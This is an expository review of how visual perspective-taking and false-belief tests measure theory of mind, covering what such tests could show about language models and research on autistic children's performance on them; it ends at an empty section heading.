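# Visual perspective-taking and false-belief tests as measures of theory of mind in language models

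## What the two kinds of test ask, and what a valid test must show

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states such as seeing, knowing and believing to others, and to predict their behaviour from those states. Psychologists measure it mostly in children, by acting out or telling a short scene and then asking about one of the people in it. In visual perspective-taking tests, they ask what that person sees, and in false-belief tests, what she thinks or will do once her belief no longer matches reality. Researchers now give both kinds of test to language models, which learn from very large amounts of text, and to multimodal models, which also take images. A child's correct answers are some evidence that the child understands other minds. Whether a model's correct answers are evidence of the same thing depends on what each question requires and how else the model could have reached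 the answer.

Both kinds of test concern a chain that runs from perceptual access through knowledge to belief and action. Perceptual access is whether an agent saw an event, heard it or learned of it from someone else. The next link is called "seeing leads to knowing": an agent who perceived a fact knows it, and one who had no access to it may not. Children use this link early. Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, describe an experiment by O'Neill in which two-year-olds watched an attractive toy being put on a high shelf, with a parent either present or absent. When the children later wanted help, they named the toy and gestured towards it more often if the parent had been absent. Bennett (1978), in *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition*, pointed out that behaviour shows what an agent thinks only if we also assume something about what the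 agent wants. For example, the question "Where will she look for it?" is about belief only if we assume that she wants to find it.

### One scene, five questions

Nora sits across a table from the respondent, who may be a child or a model. A card with the digit 6 lies on the table, the right way up for the respondent, next to a blue box and a green box. Omar handles the objects. The last two rows of the accompanying table are alternative endings.

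| What happens | Question | Right answer | Answer from the respondent's own view or knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| An upright folder stands between Nora and the card | Can she see the card? | No | Yes |
| Omar takes the folder away | What digit does she see? | 9 | 6 |
| Omar puts the card in the blue box while Nora watches | Does she know where the card is? | Yes | Yes |
| Omar moves the card to the green box while Nora watches | Where does she think the card is? | Green box | Green box |
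| Omar moves the card to the green box while Nora is out of the room | Where does she think the card is? | Blue box | Green box |

An egocentric error is an answer that gives the respondent's own view or knowledge instead of the other agent's. In the third and fourth rows, such an answer happens to be correct, so a tester would never notice the error.

"Can she see the card?" tests Level 1 visual perspective-taking, the ability to judge whether another agent can see an object. Moll and Meltzoff (2011), in *How Does It Look?*, take the distinction between levels from the psychologist John Flavell and say that children reach Level 1 at about two to two and a half years of age. The respondent is supposed to work out whether anything blocks Nora's view of the card, but saying no whenever there is a barrier gives the same answer. Only items in which the folder stands off to one side would show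 whether the respondent is using this cruder rule.

Level 2 visual perspective-taking means judging how an object or scene looks from another agent's position. In the classic test, a picture of a turtle lies between a child and an adult, and the child has to say that the adult sees it upside down. Children below four or five usually could not. The difficulty may lie partly in the wording, since three-year-olds gave Level 2 answers when Moll and Meltzoff tested them with coloured filters. Two identical white toys stood before the child, and the adult saw one of them through a blue filter. The 24 children picked the filtered toy 87% of the time when the adult asked for "the blue one" and 17% of the time when she asked for the white one.

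It is harder to tell how a respondent got a Level 2 item right. The answer that Nora sees a 9 may come from imagining the table from her chair, or from remembering that an upside-down 6 looks like a 9. Cole, Millett and colleagues (2020), in *Perspective-Taking*, make this point with coloured filters. Everyone can say that a scene looks red to a person behind a red filter, but most people cannot say what colour it looks through a red and a blue filter together, which suggests that the first answer came from knowledge about filters. Some items labelled Level 2 do not require even such knowledge. Pearson, Ropar and Hamilton (2013), in *A review of visual perspective taking in autism spectrum disorder*, discuss a task in which a doll faces one side of a cube whose sides are different colours, and a child names the colour the doll sees. They count the task as Level 1 because line of sight is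 enough to solve it.

The third question, whether Nora knows where the card is, requires the respondent to infer knowledge from access. A respondent who assumes that others know what he knows will also say yes, so the tester needs a matching item in which Nora has her back turned. Access can also be partial. *Conceptual perspective taking* (1988) reports that children from about four to six tend to think that another person who sees part of an object knows what the object is. If Nora had glimpsed only one corner of the card, she would know that a card was there but not which digit was on it.

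The last row is a false-belief test of the unexpected-transfer kind. It is modelled on the story of Maxi, which Wimmer and Perner published in 1983. Maxi puts chocolate in a cupboard and goes out, his mother moves it to a drawer, and the child being tested has to say where Maxi will look for it. *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) describes the other common form, the unexpected-contents test. A child opens a crayon box, finds candies, and has to say what Mary, who has never looked inside, will think is in it. In the last row, a respondent can answer for Nora by keeping in mind both the real location and the one she last saw, and giving the second, but naming the first box in the story would also produce the right answer.

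Nora's thought about the card is a first-order belief, a belief about the world. A second-order belief is a belief about someone else's belief. If Nora had watched the move through a gap in the door without Omar noticing, Omar would wrongly think that she believes the card is in the blue box. Bauminger and Kasari (1999), in *Theory of Mind in High-Functioning Children with Autism*, used the standard second-order test, a story by Perner and Wimmer about an ice-cream man. He tells John he will stay in the park, changes his mind in front of Mary, and later tells John about the change when Mary is not there. The child must say where Mary thinks John has gone to buy ice cream, and then why.

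### Why false belief became the decisive case

The false-belief test came out of a dispute about chimpanzees. In 1978 Premack and Woodruff asked whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett was among the commentators who replied that correctly predicting another's behaviour is not enough to show that it does. As Bloom and German reconstruct the argument, an animal that knows where the food is can expect another animal to search there without considering what the other believes, because the food really is there. The fourth row of the table has the same flaw. The answer is the green box whether the respondent goes by Nora's belief or by the truth, so a respondent can answer correctly without considering Nora at all. The fifth row has the only belief question in the scene for which belief and truth predict different answers.

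Children's errors fit this reasoning. Wellman and colleagues pooled 178 studies and found that the youngest preschoolers scored below chance and older ones above it. The youngest chose the object's real location more often than they would have by guessing, as would be expected of a respondent without the idea of a mistaken belief.

The argument rules out only one rival explanation, that the respondent is reporting reality. Bennett, commenting on the same chimpanzee work, pointed out that any single prediction might come from a "purely behavioural" computation, and he proposed testing the animal on many different cases. In one, it might see a key turned while the human is not looking, and in another, a box slip away behind a screen. If the animal keeps predicting correctly, a list of behavioural rules that covers every case becomes very long, while an explanation based on belief, such as "he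 thinks the box is still there", stays short. On this view, the evidence comes from the range of cases a respondent can handle, and success on one false-belief story, however well designed, is weak evidence.

Developmental psychologists have since identified a simple rule called perceptual access reasoning. Under this rule, an agent with access to the situation knows and acts successfully, while an agent without access does not know and acts wrongly. *The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind* applies it to a story like Nora's. She was away when the card moved, so by this rule she does not know where it is and will go to the wrong box. With two boxes, only one can be wrong, so a test-taker who follows the rule can answer correctly without considering what Nora believes.

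Two changes to the scene can reveal that a respondent is using the access rule. The first is to add a third, yellow box, which leaves two wrong places to choose from. Only someone who tracks what Nora saw has reason to prefer the blue one. The second is to add a true-belief control, a matched item in which the agent perceives the change, so that belief and reality agree. The fourth row is an example. On its own it proves little, but paired with the fifth it reveals anyone who always names the first box. A true-belief control can also reveal the access rule if Nora watches the move, leaves and comes back, because a child who uses the rule may then treat her access as broken and predict a mistake.

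Many children do fail these items. *Perceptual access reasoning*, which defends the rule as an explanation, cites data on four- and five-year-olds who pass the two-location test, fail the true-belief control and often choose the irrelevant place when there are three. Schidelko, Huemer and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do Children Who Solve False Belief Tasks Begin to Find True*, describe a different, pragmatic account of the true-belief failures. On this account, adults do not normally ask what a person thinks when she has plainly seen everything, so a child who understands belief finds the question too easy and suspects a trick. Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025), in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, designed an experiment to decide between the two accounts, but the dispute has continued. *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development*, a reply to a 2026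 critique by Fabricius, defends the usual reading but concedes that the general analysis was indecisive. It relies on one condition in which a story has two agents, one with a true belief and one with a false belief, and the analysis of that condition was formally exploratory. So even for children, for whom the test was made, a pass on the two-box story does not yet prove that the child thought about a belief.

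### What would make the answers good evidence

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. The fifth question has construct validity if respondents say "blue box" because they keep track of what Nora saw, rather than because the story named the blue box first. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard test sets) for language models and found that 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity. They recommend separately measuring the other skills a task requires. For Nora's scene, that means asking where the card is now and where it was at first, as psychologists have long done with control questions.

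Convergent validity means that scores on different tests of the same ability correlate. Suppose Omar hides the card in a tea tin and Nora has not looked inside. Respondents who do well on the test with Nora's boxes should also do well when asked what Nora thinks the tin contains.

Discriminant validity means that a test's scores do not simply track scores on tests of some other ability. Suppose Omar photographs the card in the blue box, moves it to the green one and asks where the card is in the photograph. The respondent again has to set aside the card's real location, but the question is not about anyone's belief. If scores on this item track scores on the fifth question as closely as scores on the tea tin item do, the tests may be measuring a general ability to keep track of how things used to be.

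Which tests should agree depends on the theory. Moll and Meltzoff describe a "unitary view", on which Level 2 perspective-taking and false-belief understanding both rest on understanding that the same thing can appear or be construed in more than one way. On this view, results on the second and fifth questions should agree. On the rival "asymmetry view", children understand desires, and perhaps what others see, well before they understand beliefs, so a gap between results on the two questions would not be surprising.

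A test has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in the same way in two populations. Without it, two groups can get the same score for different reasons. Both might answer "green box" to the fifth question, one because its members do not think about Nora's belief and the other because they cannot keep the real location out of their answer. Bloom and German describe a real case in which typical three-year-olds and older autistic children both fail the standard false-belief test, but only the autistic children pass the photograph version.

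A dissociation is a pattern in which one ability is intact and another impaired in the same people or systems. A group shows a single dissociation if it can say what digit Nora sees but not where she thinks the card is. Autistic children showed this pattern in some early studies, but the reason may just be that the belief question is harder. A double dissociation adds a second group with the opposite pattern, which can say where Nora thinks the card is but not what digit she sees. A difference in difficulty can then no longer explain both groups' results. Pearson and colleagues also warn that when a task is easy for everybody, scores near the maximum can hide a real difference between groups.

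### From a watched event to a written story

In a false-belief test that is acted out, a child sees a character leave the room and must infer that she missed the move. Bloom and German list the inference that Sally could not have observed the switch among the things a child must manage to pass. Written versions often state this for the reader. In retelling the Maxi story, Wellman and colleagues write that Maxi is away "(and cannot see)". The ice-cream story, as Bauminger and Kasari print it, is more explicit and includes a statement that Mary, still in the park, could not hear the conversation. The difference is one of degree, because children were also told the ice-cream story in words, but the experimenter moved dolls around a toy village as she spoke, so the children could see how far Mary was from John.

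A sentence that states what a character sees can spare a text-only model the first steps of inference. "Nora did not see Omar move the card" states her perceptual access, so the model only has to infer her belief from it, and the access rule covers that step in the two-box case. Such sentences weaken the visual questions more, because they can state the answer itself. A model can answer a Level 1 perspective-taking question just by reading if the story says "the folder hides the card from Nora", and a Level 2 question if the story says how the digit looks from her side.

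The egocentric error also changes when a model takes the test. A child sitting at the table sees a 6, which competes with the 9 that Nora sees. A model reading the story doesn't see the table from either side, and its closest equivalent to a view of its own is everything the narrator has told it, including the card's real location. It can therefore still make the child's mistake about the boxes, but to make her mistake about the digit it would need a picture, or at least a description written from one side of the table.

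A tester can require the model to infer what a character saw by leaving that out of the text. "Nora went to fetch coffee, and Omar moved the card to the green box" doesn't say what Nora saw, so the reader has to work out what she missed. For the visual questions, the tester can give only the positions of Nora, the folder and the card, or show a multimodal model a photograph of the table.

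## Autistic children who passed visual tasks and failed belief tasks

In the 1980s, psychologists looking for the source of autistic children's social difficulties considered whether these children were egocentric in Jean Piaget's sense, meaning unable to imagine any point of view but their own. Hobson tested this idea in 1984 with tasks about how a three-dimensional scene or object looks from different sides. The autistic children did no worse than typically developing children who had reached the same level on Piaget's tests of reasoning. A smaller comparison suggested that they also did as well as children with Down's syndrome of similar verbal mental age (the age at which an average child gets the same score on a language test). The autistic children's social difficulties therefore did not seem to come from a general inability to work out another person's view.

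### From views to beliefs

In 1985 Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith tested belief instead, using the Sally-Anne test. In this unexpected-transfer story, acted out with puppets, Anne moves Sally's marble from a basket to a box while Sally is away. *The cognitive basis of a biological disorder* (Frith, Morton and Leslie, 1991) reports that 16 of the 20 autistic children failed, although their mean mental age was nine and typically developing children pass from about four. *A Comparative Study of Autistic Subjects' Performance at Two Levels* (Reed and Peterson, 1990) reports that in the study's other two groups, 85% of typically developing children and 86% of children with Down's syndrome passed.

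The autistic children who failed the belief task had followed the story. They could say where Sally had put the marble, that Anne had moved it, and that Sally had not seen the move. But they did not infer that Sally would still believe the marble was where she had left it.

Frith and colleagues explained this by distinguishing two kinds of mental representation. The thought that ducks are fowl is a plain representation of the world, while the thought that some monks believe ducks are fish represents someone else's representation and is often called a metarepresentation. A person who has the second thought can predict that the monks will eat duck on Fridays without coming to believe that ducks are fish. Frith and colleagues proposed that autistic children cannot form metarepresentations. In 1988 Baron-Cohen applied this to perspective-taking. As Reed and Peterson relate his argument, a child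 can work out what someone else sees by mentally rotating a plain representation of the scene, but even the simple thought that another person knows something requires a metarepresentation. Autistic children should therefore pass visual tasks and fail tasks about knowledge and belief.

Two early tests of this prediction gave mixed results. Leslie and Frith (1988) gave one small group of autistic children a Level 1 visual task and tasks about knowledge and false belief. Their false-belief scores were close to those reported in 1985, but more children than expected passed the knowledge tasks. Reed and Peterson put the figure at 61%, while Burrell-Hodgson (2001) puts it at 44% in the doctoral thesis *Autism and theory of mind*, perhaps because they counted different questions. Leslie and Frith advised caution, since some children could have passed by guessing.

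Baron-Cohen also tested autistic children in *Perceptual role taking and protodeclarative pointing in autism* (1989), looking for an early ability whose absence might lead to their difficulty with belief. He ruled out the ability to judge what others see, because the children showed no impairment in it. They did have difficulty pointing to draw another person's attention to something, but not pointing to ask for it. These results suggest that a child may know what another person can see and still do little to direct that person's attention.

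### Four tasks for the same participants

Until 1990, no published study had compared a Level 2 visual task with a false-belief task in the same autistic participants. Psychologists had to compare Hobson's visual-task results with the 1985 false-belief results, and the two samples could have differed in age, schooling or severity of autism. Reed and Peterson therefore gave two visual and two "cognitive" tasks to one sample in Western Australia.

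The 13 autistic participants were between 4 and 29 years old, with a mean age of 12. All had normal or near-normal scores on non-verbal intelligence tests. Reed and Peterson matched each of them to a typically developing child by verbal mental age, which averaged seven years and one month. They also tested 13 pupils with intellectual disability from a special school, whose average age was close to that of the autistic group. Parents and schools would not release intelligence test scores or allow testing for either comparison group, so Reed and Peterson asked teachers to identify typically developing children who seemed unusually advanced or slow, and excluded them.

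The experimenter first checked that the participants accepted the idea that a doll can see. They had to place a doll so that it could see another doll, then place one so that it could see the experimenter, and finally say what a doll facing them could see. Everyone passed, and then did the four tasks in a fixed order.

For the Level 1 visual task, the experimenter set up two small walls that crossed at right angles and asked the participant to hide one doll from another. For the Level 2 task, she put a toy tiger, a teddy bear, a car and a tow truck on a turntable, one after another, and asked the participant to turn each so that she could see its nose, tail, front or back. The knowledge and belief tasks both used the Sally-Anne story, played twice with dolls and twice with puppets of a clown and a dog. After each move, the participant had to say where the marble was and where it had been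 before. The experimenter tested knowledge by asking whether Sally, or the clown, knew that the marble had moved. She tested belief by asking where the character would look for it and where the character thought it was. Half of the trials included a third hiding place, the experimenter's pocket.

| Task | What counted as a pass | Autistic (of 13) | Typically developing (of 13) | Intellectual disability (of 13) |
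|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 visual | Doll fully out of the other doll's sight | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| Level 2 visual | All four objects turned correctly | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| Knowledge | Three of four questions right | 3 | 11 | 8 |
| False belief | Right with two and with three hiding places, for the dolls or for the puppets | 2 | 11 | 8 |

The autistic group did significantly worse than either comparison group on both cognitive tasks. Every participant correctly answered every question about where the marble was and where it had been earlier, so forgetting the story cannot explain the failures. Eight of the 13 autistic participants passed both visual tasks and failed both cognitive ones, and one failed all four. Nobody in any group who failed a visual task passed a cognitive one.

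The controls against guessing on the cognitive tasks were not stringent, although Reed and Peterson describe their controls that way. A participant who guessed at random on the four knowledge questions would get at least three right 31% of the time. Thirteen such participants would produce about four passes, and the autistic group produced three. One of the two autistic participants who passed on false belief had failed on knowledge, which could also result from guessing. The comparison groups did far better than chance, so the difference between the groups stands, but the few autistic passes are poor evidence of understanding. The knowledge questions also didn't control for a habit of saying yes. Sally was always away when the marble moved, so the right answer was always no, and a participant with this habit would have failed regardless of what he understood. A true-belief control would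 have exposed the habit.

The evidence of intact visual perspective-taking is good for Level 1 and much weaker for Level 2. Reed and Peterson counted the turntable as a Level 2 task because the same object looks different from opposite sides, but a participant could pass by pointing the tiger's nose at the experimenter, without thinking about how the tiger would look to her. For this reason, Pearson and colleagues placed the task with the coloured cube at Level 1. The turntable also seems to have been easier than other Level 2 tests. Every typically developing child turned all four objects correctly, and the youngest was three, an age at which children usually fail with the picture of the turtle.

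Matching by verbal mental age may also have made the visual results look better than they were. The autistic group's average non-verbal mental age was over 11, which was about four years above its verbal mental age and also above the average age of the typically developing children. This higher non-verbal ability could have helped with a task about turning objects. Nearly everyone got the maximum score, so the study could not have detected a mild difficulty in any case, and later studies did not always find visual perspective-taking intact in autism. The autistic participants' failure on the belief task is more striking given their higher non-verbal ability.

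Reed's 1994 follow-up complicates the idea of a single "cognitive" deficit. She suspected that autistic people find social events hard partly because the events are brief and unpredictable. She gave autistic participants and a comparison group the Sally-Anne test and two other cognitive perspective-taking tasks, in which the characters behaved more predictably and the cues stayed in view. The autistic group did significantly worse than the comparison group on the Sally-Anne test but not on the other two. Reed attributed the difference to the lasting cues and the predictable characters.

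Her result suggests another reading of the 1990 scores. The walls and the turntable remained in view during the visual tasks, but in the belief task Sally had left and the marble had been moved before participants were questioned. The visual and cognitive tasks therefore differed in more than their need for metarepresentation. Participants remembered where the marble had been, so forgetting probably doesn't explain their failure, but they may have found it hard to use a past event to work out an answer.

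### Whether autistic children know that seeing leads to knowing

The children who failed the Sally-Anne test in 1985 knew that Sally had not seen the marble move. They might have failed to infer that she did not know about the move, or they might have understood her ignorance and failed only to infer her false belief. Tests of whether children understand that seeing leads to knowing can help distinguish these possibilities.

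In Pratt and Bryant's simple version of the seeing-leads-to-knowing test, one doll touches or lifts a closed box while another looks inside, and the child has to say which doll knows what is in it. Baron-Cohen (1998), in *Does the Study of Autism Justify Minimalist Innate Modularity?*, calls the principle that seeing leads to knowing a cornerstone of theory of mind. He notes that typically developing children of three or four can apply it, often explaining that the doll knows "because she looked". Baron-Cohen and Goodhart gave this test to 12 autistic adolescents and 12 adolescents with intellectual disability. *The ‘seeing‐leads‐to‐knowing’ deficit in autism* (1994) reports that 33% of the autistic group passed, against 75% of the other group, and calls the result robust.

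The 1994 finding was less robust than it first seemed. Lind and Bowler (2010), in *Impaired performance on see-know tasks amongst children with autism*, noticed that one table in the 1994 paper lists nine passes in the comparison group and another lists eight. With nine, the difference from the autistic group's four passes is borderline significant (p = .05, one-tailed), and with eight it is not significant (p = .11). Baron-Cohen later wrote that the autistic participants chose either doll equally often and were mostly guessing. That cannot be true of all of them, because four passed. A pass required five right answers out of five, which a guesser achieves once in 32 attempts, so a group of 12 guessers would usually contain no passes.

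Lind and Bowler also found problems in the other studies. In Leslie and Frith's study and in a 1989 study by Perner and colleagues, the comparison children had a language impairment but scored over 23 points higher on verbal IQ than the autistic children, so verbal ability could explain the results. Kazak, Collis and Lewis (1997) matched their groups better and had participants judge whether a person knew or was guessing what was in a box. The autistic children did as well as the others, but no group did better than chance, so the task may have been too hard to show a difference.

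Lind and Bowler matched each of 40 autistic children by age and verbal mental age to a child without autism. They gave the children five trials of the Pratt and Bryant test and a control task of six very short stories. In one story, Fiona goes out in the snow to build a snowman while John reads by the fire, and the child has to say who gets cold. Like the question about the box, this question requires the child to remember what each character did and infer something that nobody can see, but here the child infers a bodily state rather than a mental one.

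In Lind and Bowler's study, 60% of the autistic children passed the box task, compared with 90% of the comparison children. The autistic children also did worse on the story task (72.5% passed, compared with 92.5%), so part of their difficulty had nothing to do with understanding minds. When Lind and Bowler excluded every child who had failed the story task, the difference on the box task was still significant: 21 of the 29 remaining autistic children passed (72%), compared with 35 of the 37 remaining comparison children (95%). The pass mark was four right answers out of five, which a child who guessed would reach about 19% of the time, roughly twice as often as the probabilities in the paper imply. Even so, most of these autistic children evidently understood that the doll who looked was the one who knew.

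That is a much milder difficulty than the failures on false belief or the 23% pass rate on Reed and Peterson's knowledge question. The wording may explain some of this gap. In the test with the boxes, the experimenter says who looked inside and the child only has to link looking with knowing, whereas in the Sally-Anne story the child must first notice that Sally's absence matters. Other routes to knowledge may also be harder. Burrell-Hodgson tested whether children understood that seeing, feeling and being told lead to knowing. Of 17 autistic participants, 88% had difficulty, but so did 63% of 19 children with intellectual disability, compared with 14% of 21 typically developing children. Grammar test scores helped predict who would succeed.

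### The autistic participants who passed

All of these results are differences between groups on particular tasks. Reed and Peterson describe the difficulties they found as "neither universal nor specific to autism", since two autistic participants passed false-belief tests and five participants with intellectual disability failed them. Pass rates also vary widely between studies. Burrell-Hodgson cites a review by Happé in which 15% to 60% of autistic children passed standard first-order tests.

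Frith and colleagues gave the false-belief test and related tasks to 47 able autistic children between 8 and 19 years old. With one exception, the children who passed were all over eleven and a half and had a verbal mental age of at least five and a half. Most had a mental age well over eight. Many other children who were just as old and as able failed.

Frith and colleagues suggested that the autistic children who passed belief tasks had learned a rule, that people who miss a change behave as if they do not know about it. They thought it unlikely that these children had simply come to understand belief late. The rule resembles perceptual access reasoning but is harder to detect, because a child who expects Sally to act as if nothing has changed will choose the basket even when there is a third hiding place. The proposal also treats the same right answer as understanding in a typically developing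 child and as rule-following in an autistic one, so it needs other evidence. Frith and colleagues found it in second-order tests, which the successful autistic children still failed and children with Down's syndrome could solve.

Some autistic people, usually adults with high intelligence and good language, are exceptions to this argument because they passed second-order tests as well. Baron-Cohen cites three studies, published between 1991 and 1993, that found this. Such people may still have trouble with stories about bluff and double bluff, which suggests that some difficulty understanding mental states can remain even when someone passes the standard tests. But their results count against the claim by Frith and colleagues that the ability to understand mental states is missing in autism as such. A low pass rate in an autistic group shows that the group had more trouble with the test than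 the comparison group did, but not that any particular autistic person lacks a theory of mind.

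## How well the human dissociation has held up, and what could explain it

The evidence that autistic children succeed on visual perspective-taking tasks was always weaker than the evidence that they fail false-belief tests, because Reed and Peterson's visual tasks were so easy. When psychologists later used harder visual tasks, some found that autistic children had trouble with those too.

### Level 2: how things look from another place

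Yirmiya, Sigman and Zacks reported trouble of this kind in 1994. They tested 18 autistic and 14 typically developing children, all around twelve years old and with similar intelligence scores. Each child had to turn a table holding three or ten toys until their view of the toys matched the experimenter's. Pearson and colleagues report that the autistic children made more errors overall. They made more egocentric errors with three toys, but with ten they more often produced a view that was wrong in some other way, perhaps because ten toys are hard to keep in mind. The instruction was also hard, since one version ran to 25 words. A child who did not understand it and left the table alone would presumably have been scored as making an egocentric error.

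Tan and Harris had found no such difficulty in 1991. They asked 20 autistic children which object would be "in front" for one of two soft dolls, and the children did as well as typically developing children of similar verbal ability. But nearly everyone scored close to the maximum, as in Reed and Peterson's study.

Hamilton, Brindley and Frith (2009), in *Visual perspective taking impairment in children with autistic spectrum disorder*, pointed out that the studies with null results also lacked a spatial control. Any Level 2 task requires some spatial skill, and autistic children may have more or less of it than the comparison group. The researchers therefore designed two tasks that were nearly identical except that only one included another viewer.

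In both tasks, the experimenter put a toy, such as a panda, on a turntable and gave the child a card with four pictures of it, taken from the front, back, left and right. The child pointed to the picture that matched his own view, and the experimenter covered the panda with a flower pot. In the perspective-taking task, she then placed a doll called Susan at another side of the turntable and asked which panda Susan would see when the pot came off. Because the pot hid the panda, the child's own view competed less with Susan's. In the mental rotation task, which had no doll, the experimenter turned the turntable with the panda still covered and asked which panda the child would see. Each child did six trials of each task, and a child who guessed would get one or two right.

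The 23 autistic children were eight years old on average, with a verbal mental age of four years and four months. Hamilton and colleagues compared them with two groups of typically developing children. One group had similar vocabulary scores, and the other was equally good at mental rotation.

| Comparison group | Verbal mental age | Autistic children's mental rotation | Autistic children's perspective-taking |
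|---|---|---|---|
| Similar vocabulary | 4 years 8 months | Better | No different, with both groups at chance |
| Similar mental rotation | 6 years 10 months | No different | Worse |

Hamilton and colleagues consider the comparison with equally good rotators fairer, because scores on a set of theory-of-mind tests predicted perspective-taking among 38 of the typically developing children, while vocabulary did not. But the good rotators were two and a half years ahead of the autistic children in verbal mental age, and in an analysis of all 60 typically developing children, those with larger vocabularies did better across the two tasks. The comparison with children of similar vocabulary is also flawed, because children who are already guessing cannot do much worse. The study does show that the autistic children were worse at working out Susan's view than expected from their skill at mental rotation.

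It also linked Level 2 perspective-taking with theory of mind. Among the 60 autistic and typically developing children who took both, theory-of-mind scores accounted for 18% of the variation in perspective-taking, and age, vocabulary, diagnosis and mental rotation added nothing significant. (The paper also prints a simple correlation that would put the figure at 76%. This must be a misprint, since all five predictors together accounted for only 22%.)

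Pearson's doctoral thesis, *The Development of Visuo-Spatial Perspective Taking Skills in Autism* (2013), repeated the comparison with more able children. The 30 autistic children were about nine years old and the 30 typically developing children about seven, and the groups had nearly identical vocabulary scores. The autistic children again did better at mental rotation. The groups did not differ in perspective-taking (p = .67), and this time the result was informative because both groups could do the task rather than guessing. Pearson nevertheless concludes that autistic children are impaired at Level 2, because they performed like children two years younger. Their vocabulary was also about two years behind, so their language level would predict a delay of this size.

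The autistic children in the 2009 study averaged 3.6 out of 13 on theory-of-mind tests that included the Sally-Anne false-belief story, while children with similar vocabulary averaged 7.3. So there is good evidence that autistic children are further behind in understanding beliefs than their vocabulary would predict, but not that they are further behind in Level 2 perspective-taking. The two findings come from different samples, though. Pearson had no time to give the typically developing children the belief tests, and the children in the 2009 study were guessing on the perspective-taking questions about Susan.

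The difference between autistic and non-autistic people mostly disappears in adults. In *Investigating visual perspective taking and belief reasoning in autistic adults*, Green, Carrington and colleagues (2024) preregistered their hypotheses and asked about belief and appearance in the same scene. Their online participants were 57 people who reported an autism diagnosis and 64 who did not. A character called Kim sat at a table with a toy rabbit or a toy train on it. She left the room, and on half the trials the toy changed while she was away. A bucket then covered the toy, and Kim came back either to her old chair or to one a quarter of the way round the table. Participants had to say either what she would expect to see under the bucket or what she would actually see.

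The autistic adults did not seem to have a specific difficulty with belief, because they lost no more speed or accuracy than other people on the question about Kim's expectation. When the toy had stayed the same, they made fewer errors than the non-autistic participants, and when it had changed, the two groups did equally well on the false-belief question. Autistic participants slowed down more when Kim sat at an angle to them, whichever question they were answering. The study provides little evidence about autistic children or adults who need more support, since everyone in it could complete a long online experiment and Green and colleagues excluded 17 people who did badly on the task.

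When nobody had changed the toy, Kim expected to see exactly what she would see, so both questions had the same answer. Even so, when she sat at an angle, non-autistic adults took longer and made more errors on the question about her expectation. The belief question is therefore somewhat harder even for people with no impairment, and a single dissociation cannot rule out this difference in difficulty as the explanation. In other tasks, the question about what someone sees can be the harder one. Hamilton and colleagues suspected that their question about Susan's view was harder than a standard false-belief test, because typically developing six-year-olds still made errors on it.

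It is therefore still unclear whether autistic children are impaired at Level 2 perspective-taking. Pearson and colleagues concluded in their review that they are, but found only three studies that clearly tested it. Two of these, from 1994 and 2009, reported a difference between groups, and both have the problems described above. The evidence for the early claim that autistic children do as well as other children is no stronger.

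### Level 1: whether someone can see a thing

The evidence on Level 1 fits the original pattern better. Pearson and colleagues counted seven studies, including Reed and Peterson's, whose turntable task they reclassified from Level 2 to Level 1. Five of the seven found no significant difference between autistic and typically developing participants. In Baron-Cohen's 1989 study, for example, six toys were placed around the child, who had to say which one the experimenter was looking at. Of the autistic children, 92.5% passed, compared with 94.4% of the typically developing children.

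Two later studies with similar tasks had less encouraging results. Leekam and colleagues (1997) found that typically developing children were right every time and autistic children 67% of the time. The review counts this among the five studies without a difference because the gap was not statistically significant, but with only 12 children in each group, so large a gap is hardly a sign of equal ability. Warreyn and colleagues (2005) tested children between three and seven and found that the autistic children did worse than others of the same age. In both studies, children with lower verbal mental ages had more difficulty. Some of the toys were also behind the child, who had to locate them relative to his own body as well as the experimenter's eyes.

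Pearson's thesis contains the most direct challenge to the dissociation. She gave the same 60 children a toy with a sticker on one side, asked whether they could see the sticker, and covered the toy with a pot. The children then said whether they would see the sticker when the pot came off, whether a doll would see it from across the table, and whether they would see it from another seat. The typically developing children got 99% of these questions right and the autistic children 77%. Since the answer was always yes or no, a child who guessed would get 50%, not the 25% that the thesis gives as chance.

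That large difference may not reflect perspective-taking. A third of the score came from questions about the child's own view, and the thesis does not report scores for the questions about Jim separately. The child also had to remember where the sticker was. Some autistic children said the covered toy had disappeared. When the experimenter left the toy uncovered for these children, they still answered wrongly, which suggests they had trouble with the question itself.

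The dissociation is reasonably well supported for Level 1 perspective-taking. Many autistic children who fail false-belief tests can say whether another person sees an object, at least when everything is in front of them and they have enough language to follow the question. Younger autistic children and those with less language may acquire this ability late.

### Different routes to the same answer

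A child can work out which side of the panda Susan sees in at least two ways. He can imagine moving round the table to Susan's seat, or he can stay put and imagine turning the panda until the side that faced Susan faces him. Both methods lead to the same picture on the card. The second needs Susan only to mark a position at the edge of the table, so a child could use it without thinking about her as someone who sees.

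Pearson found signs that autistic and typically developing children favour different methods of perspective-taking. She also gave the children mental rotation trials and a task in which they matched pictures of body postures. Among typically developing children, skill at posture matching predicted perspective-taking, but mental rotation did not significantly predict it. Among autistic children, mental rotation was a strong predictor and posture matching was not. Vocabulary mattered in both groups. The autistic children's scores on theory-of-mind tests did not predict their perspective-taking. This differs from the link found in the 2009 study, but it is what one would expect if the children were mentally rotating the panda.

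This evidence is only suggestive. Each analysis used 30 children and at least five predictors, and Pearson did not test whether the predictors differed significantly between the groups. A correlation with mental rotation also does not show what a child did on any particular trial. Kessler and Thomson tested adults more directly by changing the position of the participant's own body. Posture affected how quickly participants could take another viewpoint, which makes sense if they imagined themselves moving, but not if they mentally turned the scene.

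A child could also avoid imagining the whole view by asking whether Susan can see the panda's nose, then its tail, and so on. This would turn a Level 2 task into a series of Level 1 judgements. Hamilton and colleagues think this unlikely, because Huttenlocher and Presson found in 1979 that typically developing children answer questions about a single visible feature more easily than questions about the whole appearance. If children broke questions about the whole appearance down into questions about single features, the two kinds should be about equally easy. Autistic children could still differ in whether they do this.

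### Four explanations and a photograph

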